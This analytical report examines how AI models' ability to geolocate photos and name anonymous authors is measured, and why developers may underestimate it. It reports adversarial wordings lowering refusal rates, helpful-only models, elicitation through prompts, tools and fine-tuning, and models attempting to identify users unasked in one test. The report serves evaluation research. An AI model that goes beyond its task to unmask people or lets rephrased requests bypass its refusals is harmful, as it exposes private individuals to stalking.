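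These leaks raised scores by no more than about 4%, presumably because the agents would have got most of the questions right anyway. The estimate is rough because it compares questions with and without a leak as if they were equally hard. On one set, the agent did worse when its search led to test-related websites (88% correct) than when it didn't (93%), probably because it ran into these websites more often on hard questions. Running the same questions twice, with the leaking pages blocked the second time, would give a more reliable estimate.

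Leaks could matter more in tests of whether a model can find people. A model rarely knows exactly where someone took an ordinary photograph, so finding the original page with its map coordinates would turn a wrong answer into a correct one.

To guard against this in its test with tweets, Anthropic used a filter that blocked any search containing a user's pseudonym or a passage copied word for word from a post. The filter can't catch paraphrases, so it's also useful to check the search logs, which showed no attempts to find the GeoText dataset. Wang and colleagues recommend that testers publish agents' searches, use isolated copies of the web, and keep some test items private. Their automatic check for leaked answers missed about one in six in the set they compared with human labels, so testers shouldn't rely on software alone.

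A filter also makes the test less realistic, because someone trying to find a stranger could start by searching for the exact words of a post. Blocking such searches makes the test a better measure of deduction, but its results will understate what a real user could find out.

### Luck and skewed test sets

We can only measure how much a model gains from the evidence if we know how well it would do without it. In the GeoText test, the fixed guess of New York provides that baseline. Desai and colleagues did something similar with public peer reviews. Opus correctly guessed the reviewer for 2% of the reviews when it was given only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and for 28% when it was given the review.

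A baseline has to suit the measure it is used with. Always guessing the same point in New York gives a very large median error, but it still correctly locates everyone who lives within 1 km of that point. Similarly, the models had named the centre of the right city for the 23 GeoText users whom Anthropic thought were located mostly by luck. A better baseline for results within 1 km would be to always answer with the centre of the user's own city.

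Repeating a test helps identify other lucky guesses. Desai and colleagues ran Fable five times on 1,240 Reddit comments, and its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. It was right every time for 25.0% of the comments, never for 63.2%, and sometimes for the other 11.8%. Fable was right all five times on 93% of comments by the users it knew best and on 0.4% of comments by users it did not know at all, a difference that luck alone would not produce.

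Running the same test twice also shows which differences are too small to matter. To test whether models judged a text's origin by its date, the researchers changed every year in 190 texts to 2026. Opus changed its verdict on the prose of four texts, the same number as when they reran the original texts. DeepSeek changed 30 of its verdicts on whose ideas a text contained, compared with 11 in a repeat run, so the dates probably influenced it.

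However, repeats on the same comments don't show how much the score would change with different comments. For 1,240 independent comments, that uncertainty is about 2.6 percentage points in either direction, larger than the whole range of the five runs. It is larger still if a few people wrote many of the texts. If each of them wrote m texts, and ρ is the correlation between results for texts by the same person, the effective sample size is:

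effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

The 398 private reviews came from six people, about 66 each. If ρ is 0.2, an illustrative value, they provide as much information as 28 independent reviews. The margin of error around Fable's 56% would then be 18 points instead of 5.

### Choosing the best of several models

Anthropic's figure of 135 users counts anyone whom at least one of six models located to within 1 km. This is a reasonable estimate of how many people have revealed enough to be found, but a poor one of how often a model will find them, because each extra model is another chance for a lucky guess.

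Suppose that 80 of the 1,697 users have left clear clues, and that every model finds all of them. For each of the other 1,617, a model has a 1% chance of guessing a point within 1 km. With k models whose guesses are independent, the expected number of "located" users is:

located = 80 + 1,617 · (1 − 0.99ᵏ)

| Models | Found from clues | Found by luck | Total | Share due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
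| 1 | 80 | 16 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 80 | 32 | 112 | 29% |
| 3 | 80 | 48 | 128 | 38% |
| 6 | 80 | 95 | 175 | 54% |

The total is almost twice as high with six models as with one, although the additional models did not find anyone else from clues. In practice, models often make the same guess, so there would be fewer extra lucky hits, and none if all six always named the same point.

Anthropic counted only users whom a model placed "reliably", which presumably means in repeated attempts. This removes guesses that change between attempts, but not lucky guesses that come from habitually naming the city centre, because the model repeats those every time. That may be why 23 lucky guesses remained.

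The count also relies on information that a real user would not have. The tester knows which of the six answers is right, while someone looking for a stranger gets up to six different locations and has to choose. The total of 135 users shows only that the best single model found at least 23 of them, since six models that each found 22 or fewer could have found at most 132 between them. Reporting each model's own count would show how many the best one found.

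### Acting only on confident answers

Someone using a model on a stranger can't check its answers against the truth, but can ignore those the model is unsure about. Whether this works depends partly on *calibration*, meaning how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Testers often sort the answers into bands by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

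ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, and N is the total. A score of zero is perfect. *GeoGuessBench*, a test of 15 models on street-level photographs, reports 0.012 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 0.315 for o3.

A model's confidence can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. Gemini 3 Pro stated an average confidence of 98% and named the right country 95% of the time. A model that reports 98% confidence in every answer can be well calibrated if it is nearly always right, but its confidence won't help anyone find the mistakes. o3's average confidence was 69%, although it named the right country 93% of the time. It may have been underconfident, or it may have been rating its exact coordinates rather than the country. Testers should tell the model what counts as a right answer before asking how confident it is.

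Someone who acts only on confident answers needs a model whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Desai and colleagues report how often models were right when their stated confidence was at least 25%. The last column is calculated from their other figures. All the figures are for public texts.

| Model | Right overall | Answers with at least 25% confidence | Right among these | Right among the rest |
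|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 25.0% | 86.6% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 28.7% | 52.8% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 26.7% | 52.6% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 16.0% | 52.2% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 72.0% | 7.4% | under 1% |

Fable is underconfident, with an average stated confidence of about 17% and an accuracy of 27%. But its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones very well.

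For every 1,000 texts, a user who acts only on answers with at least 25% confidence would get about 217 right names and 33 wrong ones. Desai and colleagues conclude that such a user would "be right almost every time", which seems too strong when more than one name in eight is wrong. That accuracy may be good enough for somebody who wants to harass critics and doesn't mind targeting the wrong person, but not for an employer trying to find out who wrote a complaint. If accusing the wrong person does nine times as much harm as finding the right one does good, the earlier formula requires more than 90% certainty, and Fable's 87% falls short. Very confident mistakes were much rarer, with only 0.3% of all Fable's answers naming the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more.

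Asking the same question several times is no safer a way to identify dependable answers. In the five runs on Reddit comments, Fable gave the same name every time for 404 comments. It was right about 310 of them (77%) and gave the same wrong name in all five runs for the other 94.

The 87% also depends on whose texts the user submits. Fable could name the writer of 27% of the texts in this test, and many of those writers had written a lot online. Suppose a company submits anonymous complaints from its staff, and Fable can name the writer of only 2.7% of them. If Fable is confident about the writers it can name as often as before, and confidently wrong about the others as often as before, every 1,000 complaints will produce about 22 right names and 45 wrong ones, so only a third of its confident answers will be right. The company could not tell this from the stated confidence, which would look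 the same as in the test.

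## Why developers underestimate what their models can deduce

In 2023 OpenAI tested a model's geolocation ability, called it a privacy concern, and played down its precision. This is the clearest public case of a developer underestimating what a model can infer, though even this case is arguable. Developers' private expectations are mostly unknown, because a company that publishes nothing about an ability may have overlooked it or may have measured it without publishing the results.

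### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

OpenAI seems to have measured a model's ability to geolocate photographs before ChatGPT existed. *Geolocation*, a set of Georgia Tech lecture slides by the computer scientist James Hays, lists OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP, an image model that learned from captions, among the results on IM2GPS, a standard set of photographs.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI tested "broad geolocation", such as naming the city in a picture, and warned that the ability could expose people who do not want to be found. But it added that "in most cases" the model's abilities "generally do not go deeper than the level of identifying a city", which made it less likely that someone could find a person's precise location with the model alone. OpenAI gave no score alongside this claim.

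*Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V on IM2GPS with a prompt that led it step by step from larger areas to smaller ones. GPT-4V placed 24% of the photographs within 1 km and 53% within 25 km, with a median error of 13 km. At 1 km, it did better than every other system in the comparison, including models built only for geolocation; the next best placed 22%.

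Alan Ritter, who worked on this study with Hays, later told Georgia Tech that OpenAI had dismissed the privacy concern and claimed the model could recognise only cities and famous monuments. "We found that wasn't the case," he said. This is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which did describe geolocation as a privacy concern. Its claim about precision also fits the researchers' own result, since the model found the exact area 24% of the time and in most cases got no closer than the city.

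The reassurance OpenAI drew from the claim is harder to defend. Suppose a model has a 24% chance of locating each of a person's photographs to within 1 km, independently of the others. With ten photographs, it has a 94% chance (1 − 0.76¹⁰) of locating at least one. In practice, one person's photographs resemble each other, so the chances aren't independent, and a stranger wouldn't know which of the ten answers was right. Still, "not in most cases" offers little protection to people who post often.

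OpenAI's next major model was GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside *red teamers*, people who look for harmful behaviour in a model, explored subjects that included geolocation and identifying people. The card's table of risks and safeguards deals mainly with voice and omits geolocation. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that it had found no risks from text and images beyond those in its earlier cards, so its public position on the newer model was still its 2023 judgement. Luo and colleagues later found that GPT-4o was very precise on the few photographs for which it gave a location.

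In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card for o3 and o4-mini that described how these models crop images and search the web while reasoning (OpenAI, 2025). The image tests in its safety section covered sexual content, self-harm, identifying people and unsupported guesses about them, but not working out where a photo was taken. Two days later, PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) printed OpenAI's full response about o3 locating photos. OpenAI said it had trained models to refuse some requests, had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored for abuse.

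OpenAI knew that o3 could locate photographs, because the same statement presented this as useful in emergencies. *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*, from the technology blog Manual do Usuário, suggests that an example in OpenAI's launch announcement started the trend. The ability wasn't new either. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* cites TechCrunch's finding that GPT-4o gave the same correct answer as o3 "more often than not". None of this shows how accurate OpenAI had expected o3 to be.

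OpenAI came closest to admitting uncertainty a month later, when it demonstrated its reasoning models' geospatial abilities. Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025) quotes the company's speaker as saying OpenAI was in the "very, very early stages of figuring out what these models can do". The remark seems to have been about the models in general, so it is weak evidence about geolocation.

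Anthropic published the results of what it described as new geolocation tests on 10 September 2026, in a post that complemented a separate report on people who had already misused AI models for surveillance and weapons work. The figures therefore became public only after such misuse had begun, not as part of the models' release. Anthropic didn't say in the post when it first noticed the ability, or whether it had run similar tests privately.

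### Refusal tests in place of ability tests

OpenAI's three cards contain many more figures on what its models refuse to deduce than on what they can deduce.

| System card | Geolocation | Identifying people | Guessing hidden traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, 2023 | Tested on naming cities | Refused over 98% of requests; accuracy "steered" to 0% | Tested for refusals |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Explored by red teamers | From voices: 98% of improper requests refused | 84% of answers safe |
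| o3, 2025 | Not among the image safety tests | Refused 100% of ordinary and 95% of adversarial requests | Refused 99% and 92% |

OpenAI tested GPT-4V on pictures of people, including celebrities and members of Congress, and wrote that it had *steered* the model's accuracy at identifying them to 0%. This figure shows that the training to refuse worked, but it doesn't show how many of these people the model would have recognised without that training.

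If refusals are unrelated to how hard a case is, then:

share named correctly = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when the model answers

Suppose two models each refuse 98% of requests to name a person. When they answer, one is right 10% of the time and the other 90%. In a test with 500 requests, the first gives one correct name and the second nine, so both look harmless. If somebody finds a wording that lowers the refusal rate to 20%, the first names 8% of people correctly and the second 72%.

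The o3 card shows that the wording of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. The older model o1 refused every ordinary request to identify a person, but only 77% of adversarial ones, which are phrased to get around the refusal. OpenAI didn't publish how often o1 was right in the other 23%. It described the test as a study of "the models' ability to identify people in photos", although a model got a perfect score by identifying nobody.

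The tests of hidden traits have a different problem, because OpenAI's definition assumes what a test should find out. OpenAI defines an *ungrounded inference* as one that the available information doesn't justify. Its example is the question "what job does she have?" about a woman in a picture, which it says a picture alone typically can't answer. Yet in Tömekçe and colleagues' study, the same model usually agreed with human guesses about people's occupations from pictures they had posted. This doesn't refute OpenAI, since the guesses may have been wrong, but a test that counts only refusals as correct can't show which of these questions a model can answer.

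OpenAI measured some relevant knowledge when it used PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts about people, to study how often its models invent facts. The o3 model answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1. Its greater knowledge of individuals could help it recognise them from clues.

Refusal tests are a well-documented gap in what OpenAI published, but they may not have caused it to underestimate its models. In 2023, the company listed an accuracy test for identifying people, and it may have seen much more informative results than it released.

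### Abilities that nobody set out to train

Hays told Georgia Tech that models are "surprisingly good at geolocation right out of the box", without being trained for it. Jay and colleagues reached the same conclusion in February 2025, two months before o3's release. A company that trains a model to write software will measure how well it does so, but a developer might have no reason to check geolocation if it is a by-product of learning from captioned pictures.

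But outsiders don't know what developers train their models on. OpenAI may have trained o3 on geolocation deliberately, as one of Scott Alexander's readers argued. Even if the ability arose by accident, that can't explain why OpenAI described it so cautiously in 2023, because the company had already thought to test it. It also knew that users might ask where a photo was taken. Of the requests sampled from GPT-4V's early users, 20% were for general explanations or descriptions of an image, including questions such as "where" or "who is this?"

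The explanation fits authorship identification better. Few people would buy a chatbot because it can name the writer of an anonymous review, and the evidence that models can do this comes mainly from journalists and academics. Even here, it is unclear whether developers failed to notice the ability or chose not to publish what they found.

An ability can exceed expectations even when developers train for it and measure it closely, as they do with software work. Before o3's release, METR, a non-profit that tests how well models work on their own, found that the model did better on longer technical tasks, including software work, than projected from earlier trends.

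### Weak prompts and outdated results

A test can also understate what a model can deduce by requiring too little detail. OpenAI's example of broad geolocation was naming a city, and a model that names the right city gets no credit for also knowing the street. The company's accuracy tests for GPT-4V had the model choose from five options. If the geolocation test did the same, it could show only whether the model picked the right place from a short list.

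Mendes and colleagues give an example of how much a follow-up question can add. When someone asked GPT-4V which country a photograph showed, it answered the United States, based on the language of the signs and the prices in dollars. When asked about the menu on a food truck, it inferred from a telephone area code that the place was New Orleans. A tester who stopped after the first question would have recorded only the country. The researchers collected 1,000 such conversations, with about four exchanges each.

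The amount of reasoning also matters, particularly when the model's confidence is low. Desai and colleagues varied how much effort Claude Fable 5.2 put into identifying who wrote Reddit comments. For users that Fable rated very familiar, its accuracy rose only from 88% at low effort to 89% at maximum. For those it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. A developer who tested only at low effort to save money would have found that prolific users were easy to recognise, but wrongly concluded that most others were safe.

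Some testers limit their models on purpose, so the scores may be too low. Anthropic suspected that its models would have located Twitter users more accurately with unrestricted web search, permission to identify the users, and more time to build a file on each one. It wrote that it wanted to be cautious about whether and how to investigate further. This caution is reasonable, because an unrestricted test on real people would do to them what the developer wants to prevent.

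Some estimates are too low because models have improved since they were made, rather than because the prompts were weak. Researchers long dismissed asking a chatbot whether AI had written a text. In May 2026, many people mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude this about a prize-winning story, whose author was later cleared of misconduct. By November, Desai and colleagues had found that the best models were as good at this as specialised detectors. With the same prompt, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right only 55% of the time, when always answering "human" would have scored 50%, so the sceptics had been roughly right about the models of 2024.

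OpenAI's 2024 footnote carries the same risk, since it relied on earlier system cards to describe a newer model's risks. Even a careful measurement of GPT-4V would have been a poor guide to GPT-4o and a worse one to o3.

### Averages that hide the strongest cases

An average can make an ability look harmless when it is already dangerous for some people. Jay and colleagues summarised their results by noting that many models had median errors below 300 km, roughly the straight-line distance from London to Paris. A model with a median error of 300 km could still find the exact street for one photograph in ten, but a developer who sees only the median might think there is little danger.

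The averages for authorship are even more misleading. Fable scored 32% on stories overall, which may sound like a moderate risk to every writer, but it recognised all the best-known authors and almost none of the unknown ones.

A test that reports only an overall average hides which people a model can recognise and the many it has no chance of recognising. The harm depends on who the recognisable people are. Nobody is harmed when a model recognises a bestselling novelist from a story published under the novelist's own name, but the same ability could expose a prolific forum user who writes anonymously about an employer.

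### How much people think a clue reveals

A developer deciding what to test has to imagine what a model could work out from a picture or text, and would naturally begin with what a person could work out. A holiday photograph that seems to show only sand and waves can contain useful information that few people can interpret, so the developer may wrongly conclude that it contains none.

Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. The fact-checkers at The Paper rated the difficulty of their photographs beforehand, but their ratings were poor predictors of which ones the AI tools located. In February 2026, ten months after the o3 photographs spread, Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* still described geolocation as one of the "most surprising" abilities of new AI systems, and said most people did not know that widely available tools could do it.

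This shows that the public misjudged the models, not that developers did. Developers' staff see test results that nobody else does, and some of them had studied geolocation for years. A direct test would be to have a developer's employees predict which photographs an unreleased model will locate, then compare their predictions with the model's answers. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so this explanation is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

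### Risk lists that favour biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic's post describes cybersecurity and biological risk as "among the best-studied domains" of AI misuse. According to OpenAI's system cards, the company's framework for the most serious risks covered biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement when it released o3. In 2024 the list had included persuasion and model autonomy. Neither version had a category for locating or identifying people.

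For the tracked risks, OpenAI tested "helpful-only" versions of its models, trained to answer even unsafe requests, instead of relying on refusals. On questions about creating biological threats, the helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% in every category, while the versions intended for release refused all the questions about operational planning. OpenAI warned that these scores were a lower bound, because better prompts or further training might raise them.

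OpenAI knew how to measure a model's ability separately from its willingness, and did so in the same document in which it reported only refusal rates for identifying people. This is probably the strongest evidence about why the published figures are such a poor measure of inference ability. The company seems to have put its effort into the risks it considered most serious. That may have been sensible, since a biological attack could kill many more people than a stalker, but it left more common harms with weaker tests.

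Privacy was always on the list of risks to some extent. OpenAI had a heading for it in 2023, red teamers examined geolocation in 2024, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project behind Privacy International's report. But listing a risk doesn't guarantee that anyone will thoroughly measure the abilities behind it.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

It would be easier to excuse developers for underestimating their models if some abilities really did appear without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as arithmetic with three-digit numbers, on which scores stayed near chance for smaller models and then rose sharply for larger ones. If abilities generally develop like this, testing today's model reveals little about what the next one will be able to do.

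*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps in model ability come from pass-or-fail scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, so the chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, that chance rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A tester who counts only perfect answers sees almost no success and then a sudden jump, even though the model's accuracy on each digit improved gradually. The paper reports that more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, showed up under just two metrics, both of which score an answer as either right or wrong.

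Desai and colleagues tested whether recent models can tell AI prose and ideas from human ones, and their test illustrates the effect. The fourth column shows each model's prose score multiplied by its ideas score.

| Model | Prose right | Ideas right | Product | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 55% | 54% | 30% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 75% | 80% | 60% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83% | 79% | 66% | 63% |
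| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 94% | 97% | 91% | 91% |

In every row, the share of texts for which a model got both answers right is close to the product of its two separate scores. This share more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, although each separate score rose by less than half. A developer who followed only the combined score would have had more reason to be surprised.

A distance limit can have a similar effect in geolocation. Suppose the logarithms of a model's errors follow a bell curve around the median error m, in kilometres. Then:

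share within 1 km = Φ(−log₁₀(m) / σ)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and σ measures the spread of the errors. About two-thirds of them lie within a factor of 10^σ of the median. The table shows six invented generations of a model, each with about a third of the previous one's median error. The third column assumes photographs of similar difficulty (σ = 0.5), and the last column assumes photographs of very mixed difficulty (σ = 2.2).

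| Generation | Median error | Within 1 km, similar photographs | Within 1 km, mixed photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 km | under 0.01% | 13% |
| 2 | 100 km | under 0.01% | 18% |
| 3 | 32 km | 0.1% | 25% |
| 4 | 10 km | 2% | 32% |
| 5 | 3.2 km | 16% | 41% |
| 6 | 1 km | 50% | 50% |

Given similar photographs, the first three generations of models locate almost nobody, and the last locates half the people. A tester who counted only guesses within 1 km could have dismissed the ability for three generations, even though the median error was falling at a constant rate.

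The column for mixed photographs, which is more realistic for large tests, shows no jump. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km and placed 23.7% of photographs within 1 km, which implies a σ of about 2.2. The fit is rough, partly because no error on Earth can exceed about 20,000 km, but it suggests that pass-or-fail scoring explains little of the surprise about geolocation in general. Such scoring could still explain surprises about a narrow group of pictures, such as ordinary back gardens, if they are all about equally hard.

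Wei and colleagues had already considered the objection about scoring. They called it incomplete because some jumps occur in tasks where the model only has to choose a category, so there is no long answer in which small errors could add up. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even under smoother metrics. Schaeffer and other researchers later examined why multiple-choice scores remain hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), they concluded that forecasting these scores requires predicting how likely a model is to choose each wrong option, as well as the right one.

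Better metrics therefore remove some surprises, but probably not all of them. A jump that comes from the choice of metric can still matter to people. Even if a model's error falls smoothly from 10 km to 1 km, the smaller error may let a violent ex-partner find someone who is hiding from them.

### Evidence against a general pattern of underestimation

Developers and journalists sometimes overstate what models can deduce. Anthropic described its models as approaching superhuman geolocation, but when Postma and Ramalho tested the claim, they found many misses as well as big improvements. PetaPixel based its "scary good" headline on eight photographs. It counted five answers as correct, though it had marked only four "Correct" and the fifth, about a mile off in Athens, "Almost". For one of the four, a picture of Istanbul, ChatGPT confidently named the wrong district when pressed.

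Newer models aren't always better. In Bellingcat results republished by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, and Grok 4 did only slightly better than Grok 3 and worse than older versions of Gemini and GPT. Anyone who had assumed steady progress would have overestimated both new models. Such cases get less attention than the successes because few people share a photograph that a chatbot failed to locate. This makes underestimation look more common than it is.

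General test scores can also predict some of these abilities quite well. Desai and colleagues compared 61 models' accuracy at detecting AI prose and ideas with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The correlation was r = 0.94, so differences in general ability account for about 88% of the variation in accuracy. This suggests a developer could have anticipated much of the improvement without testing for it separately.

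The prediction would still have been imprecise. With r = 0.94, the typical error is √(1 − r²), or about a third, of the standard deviation in accuracy among models. If that standard deviation were 20 percentage points, a forecast based on the index would typically miss by about 7 points.

The correlation also concerns telling AI writing from human writing, which any capable model might learn from the many examples online. Naming a particular writer depends on whether that person's writing was in the training data, which a general index doesn't measure. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same median error on photographs but differed greatly in how many they placed within 1 km, so even two scores from the same test can rank models differently. A developer can use a trend like this only for an ability already measured in several earlier models.

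## Testing before release: drawing out full ability and finding what nobody listed

Before releasing a model, a developer has to find out how good the model is at the deductions on the test list, and whether the list leaves any out. A model can score below its real ability if testers write poor prompts, give it too little time or let it refuse, and the scores don't cover abilities that nobody thought to test.

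### Why a score is a lower bound

If s(e) is the score a model would get with a particular elicitation set-up e (prompt, thinking time, tools and training), then:

ability = the largest s(e) over all possible set-ups

Testers can try only a few set-ups, so their best score is a lower bound on the model's ability, if they have ruled out leaks, memorised answers and luck. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different prompts and training methods reveal different fractions of what a model can do. It proposes reporting the gap between the results so far and a calculated upper limit. Nobody seems to have calculated such a limit for finding or naming people, so for now developers can only raise the lower bound.

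Changing the prompt is the easiest way to draw out a model's full ability. When Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to list its observations along with its verdict, it became more than 10 percentage points better at recognising that a person had supplied the ideas for an AI-written text. Claude Fable 5.2 also named the author of 43% of stories over 4,000 words but only 14% of those under 500, so a tester who supplies only short excerpts will probably get a lower score.

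More thinking time helps most when the model has little information about a person. The table shows how often Fable named the right user from comments by 216 Reddit accounts, at each of four effort settings.

| Fable's familiarity with the user | Low effort | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 7% | 18% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 72% | 71% | 85% |
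| Very familiar | 88% | 90% | 90% | 89% |

A tester who stopped at medium effort would have concluded that extra thinking didn't help with users who were only slightly familiar to the model. The exact size of the gain above medium effort is uncertain because this group had only 19 accounts. The small gain for very familiar users is specific to Fable. Opus 5.5 improved from 76% to 88% and Gemini 4 Argon from 71% to 82% on the users most familiar to each model.

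### What tools and training add

Tools do not always raise scores. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that estimates how hard a photograph is to locate and then chooses its tools. It can crop out revealing details, run a reverse image search, or reuse prompts that worked on similar pictures. If its answer is incomplete or poorly supported, it tries another approach.

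The researchers compared o3 with and without the agent on 1,000 Flickr photographs. On the 349 they classed as difficult, the agent raised the share with the right city from 9.7% to 11.7% and the share with the right country from 35.5% to 40.1%. The share of "unknown" answers fell much more, from 45.8% to 22.6%. The agent mainly made o3 guess more often, since o3 answered about 81 more of these photographs but got only about 16 more countries and 7 more cities right.

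Over all 1,000 photographs, the share placed in the right city rose from about 28% to 30%. Some of the pictures may have been in o3's training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that this would help both versions equally, but it could also hide part of the agent's benefit, because tools add nothing when a model has already memorized the answer.

Some tools made results worse. On photographs of moderate difficulty, reverse image search lowered the share placed in the right country from 60% to 51%, probably because it returned similar-looking places elsewhere. A fixed combination of reverse search and reused prompts did about as well overall as the agent that chose its own tools. Testers therefore need to try tools separately and in combination, since a model given every tool at once may not perform at its best. Postma and Ramalho describe promising early results from Bellingcat's own tools for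 AI agents but give no figures, so those results can't be compared with these.

Further training can also reveal or add ability. The Decoder describes GeoVista, a system built on a small open-weight model with seven billion parameters. Its developers first trained it on 2,000 examples with reasoning and tool calls written by commercial models, then used reinforcement learning on 12,000 more. It learned to enlarge parts of a picture and search the web, and performed nearly as well as leading commercial models of the time. An open-weight model's score at release is therefore weak evidence of what it could do after others develop it further.

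### Removing refusals and the testers' own limits

Testers can bypass refusals by using a version of the model trained to answer everything, as OpenAI already does for biological risks. Nobody has published a comparison of results before and after such training for finding or naming people, but other evidence suggests the difference could be large. Fable, for example, refused far more often in Claude Code than through the API.

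Zhang and colleagues added a visible notice to photographs saying that geolocation was prohibited. With the notice, o3 answered "unknown" for 94% of the photographs, up from 33%, and named the right country for 6%, down from 50%. The notice did not make the places any harder to recognise, so nearly all of the drop came from o3 declining to answer.

Sometimes the testers' own rules hold a model back, as Anthropic suspects happened in its test with anonymous Twitter users. The best models' median errors were all close to 20 km, which could mean that the models are equally able or that the rules kept them all from doing better. Running the unrestricted version of the test on a few people who have agreed to it would help show which is true.

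When testers try many set-ups, the best result is partly luck. Zhang and colleagues compared seven. If seven equally good set-ups each found the right city about 10% of the time, and each was tested on a different set of 349 photographs, the best would on average score about 2 percentage points above its true level. That is as large as the agent's gain on difficult pictures. Zhang and colleagues used the same photographs for every set-up, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. The usual solution is to use one group of photographs to choose the set-up and another to measure the score that is reported.

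### Letting experts try what they like

These methods improve the measurement of abilities that somebody has already thought of. To find others, a developer can give specialists early access without a fixed task. Much of what the public knows about models' inference ability came from people experimenting out of curiosity, as Piper did when she pasted an unpublished column into Claude.

Desai and colleagues show how one question leads to the next by using almost the same prompt to ask whether an AI had written a text, which company's AI had written it, and which person had written a human text. Opus 5.5 and Argon named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

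They and Fable also wrongly attributed at least 89% of texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. This fits Anthropic's reports that the developers of both had trained models on Claude's output, although a model might also guess Claude when it doesn't recognise a style. Such guessing is less likely to explain the Kimi result, because Fable had usually recognised earlier Kimi models. The authorship test had produced evidence about how a competitor built its product, which few developers would have included in a list of abilities to check.

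Experts mostly test for abilities they know how to verify. An investigator will test street scenes and a literary scholar will test prose, but neither is likely to ask whether a model can deduce an illness from a year of shopping lists. A small group with a few weeks of access will also miss things that millions of users find after release.

### Having models invent the tests

Automated discovery replaces the experts with another model. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) calls this model the scientist and the model under test the subject. The scientist looks at a sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new type of task, and writes code to set and score it. It discards proposals too similar to existing ones. The subject then attempts the task several times, and the system records consistent success as an ability and consistent failure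 as a weakness.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. About a fifth of proposals were still new at the end of the run, so the search was far from running out of new tasks.

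The method's findings depend on which model acts as the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over that role, it produced 2,873 new tasks for the same subject, many of them more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several models as scientists.

The method has a more serious weakness for deductions about people. A scientist model can invent a puzzle and its solution, but it can't invent a real anonymous review and the name of its author. If it asked the subject model to name the author of a made-up text, there would be no right answer. The study also covered only single text exchanges, without photographs or web searches. The automatic judge was somewhat too generous and agreed less with people on very difficult tasks, where surprising abilities are most likely to appear. Lu and colleagues recommend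 using the method in addition to other safety tests.

A developer could get around the missing answers by giving the scientist a private collection of real material labelled with known facts, and letting it propose which facts to deduce from which material. For example, it might propose deducing a writer's first language or the year a photograph was taken. This could reveal unexpected combinations of material and fact, but only for facts that the collection records.

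*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a more efficient successor. A model divides a subject area into specific abilities and writes tasks for each. The system then estimates how the model being tested will do on abilities it hasn't been tested on yet, and uses those estimates to choose the most informative tests. This revealed differences between models that their overall scores had hidden. But somebody still has to name the subject area, so the method would help less with risks a developer has never considered, such as a model identifying who wrote a text, than with those it already worries about, such as geolocation.

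### Reading what models do without being asked

A model may also reveal an ability while doing something else. When Anthropic's staff read the records of its Twitter test, they found that models regularly tried to identify users in order to locate them. The task was to find a home area and the score was a distance, so nobody could have learned this from the scores alone.

These attempts show what models tend to try, but not how often they succeed. Anthropic had replaced the users' names with codes, and a tester without the real names can't check an identification.

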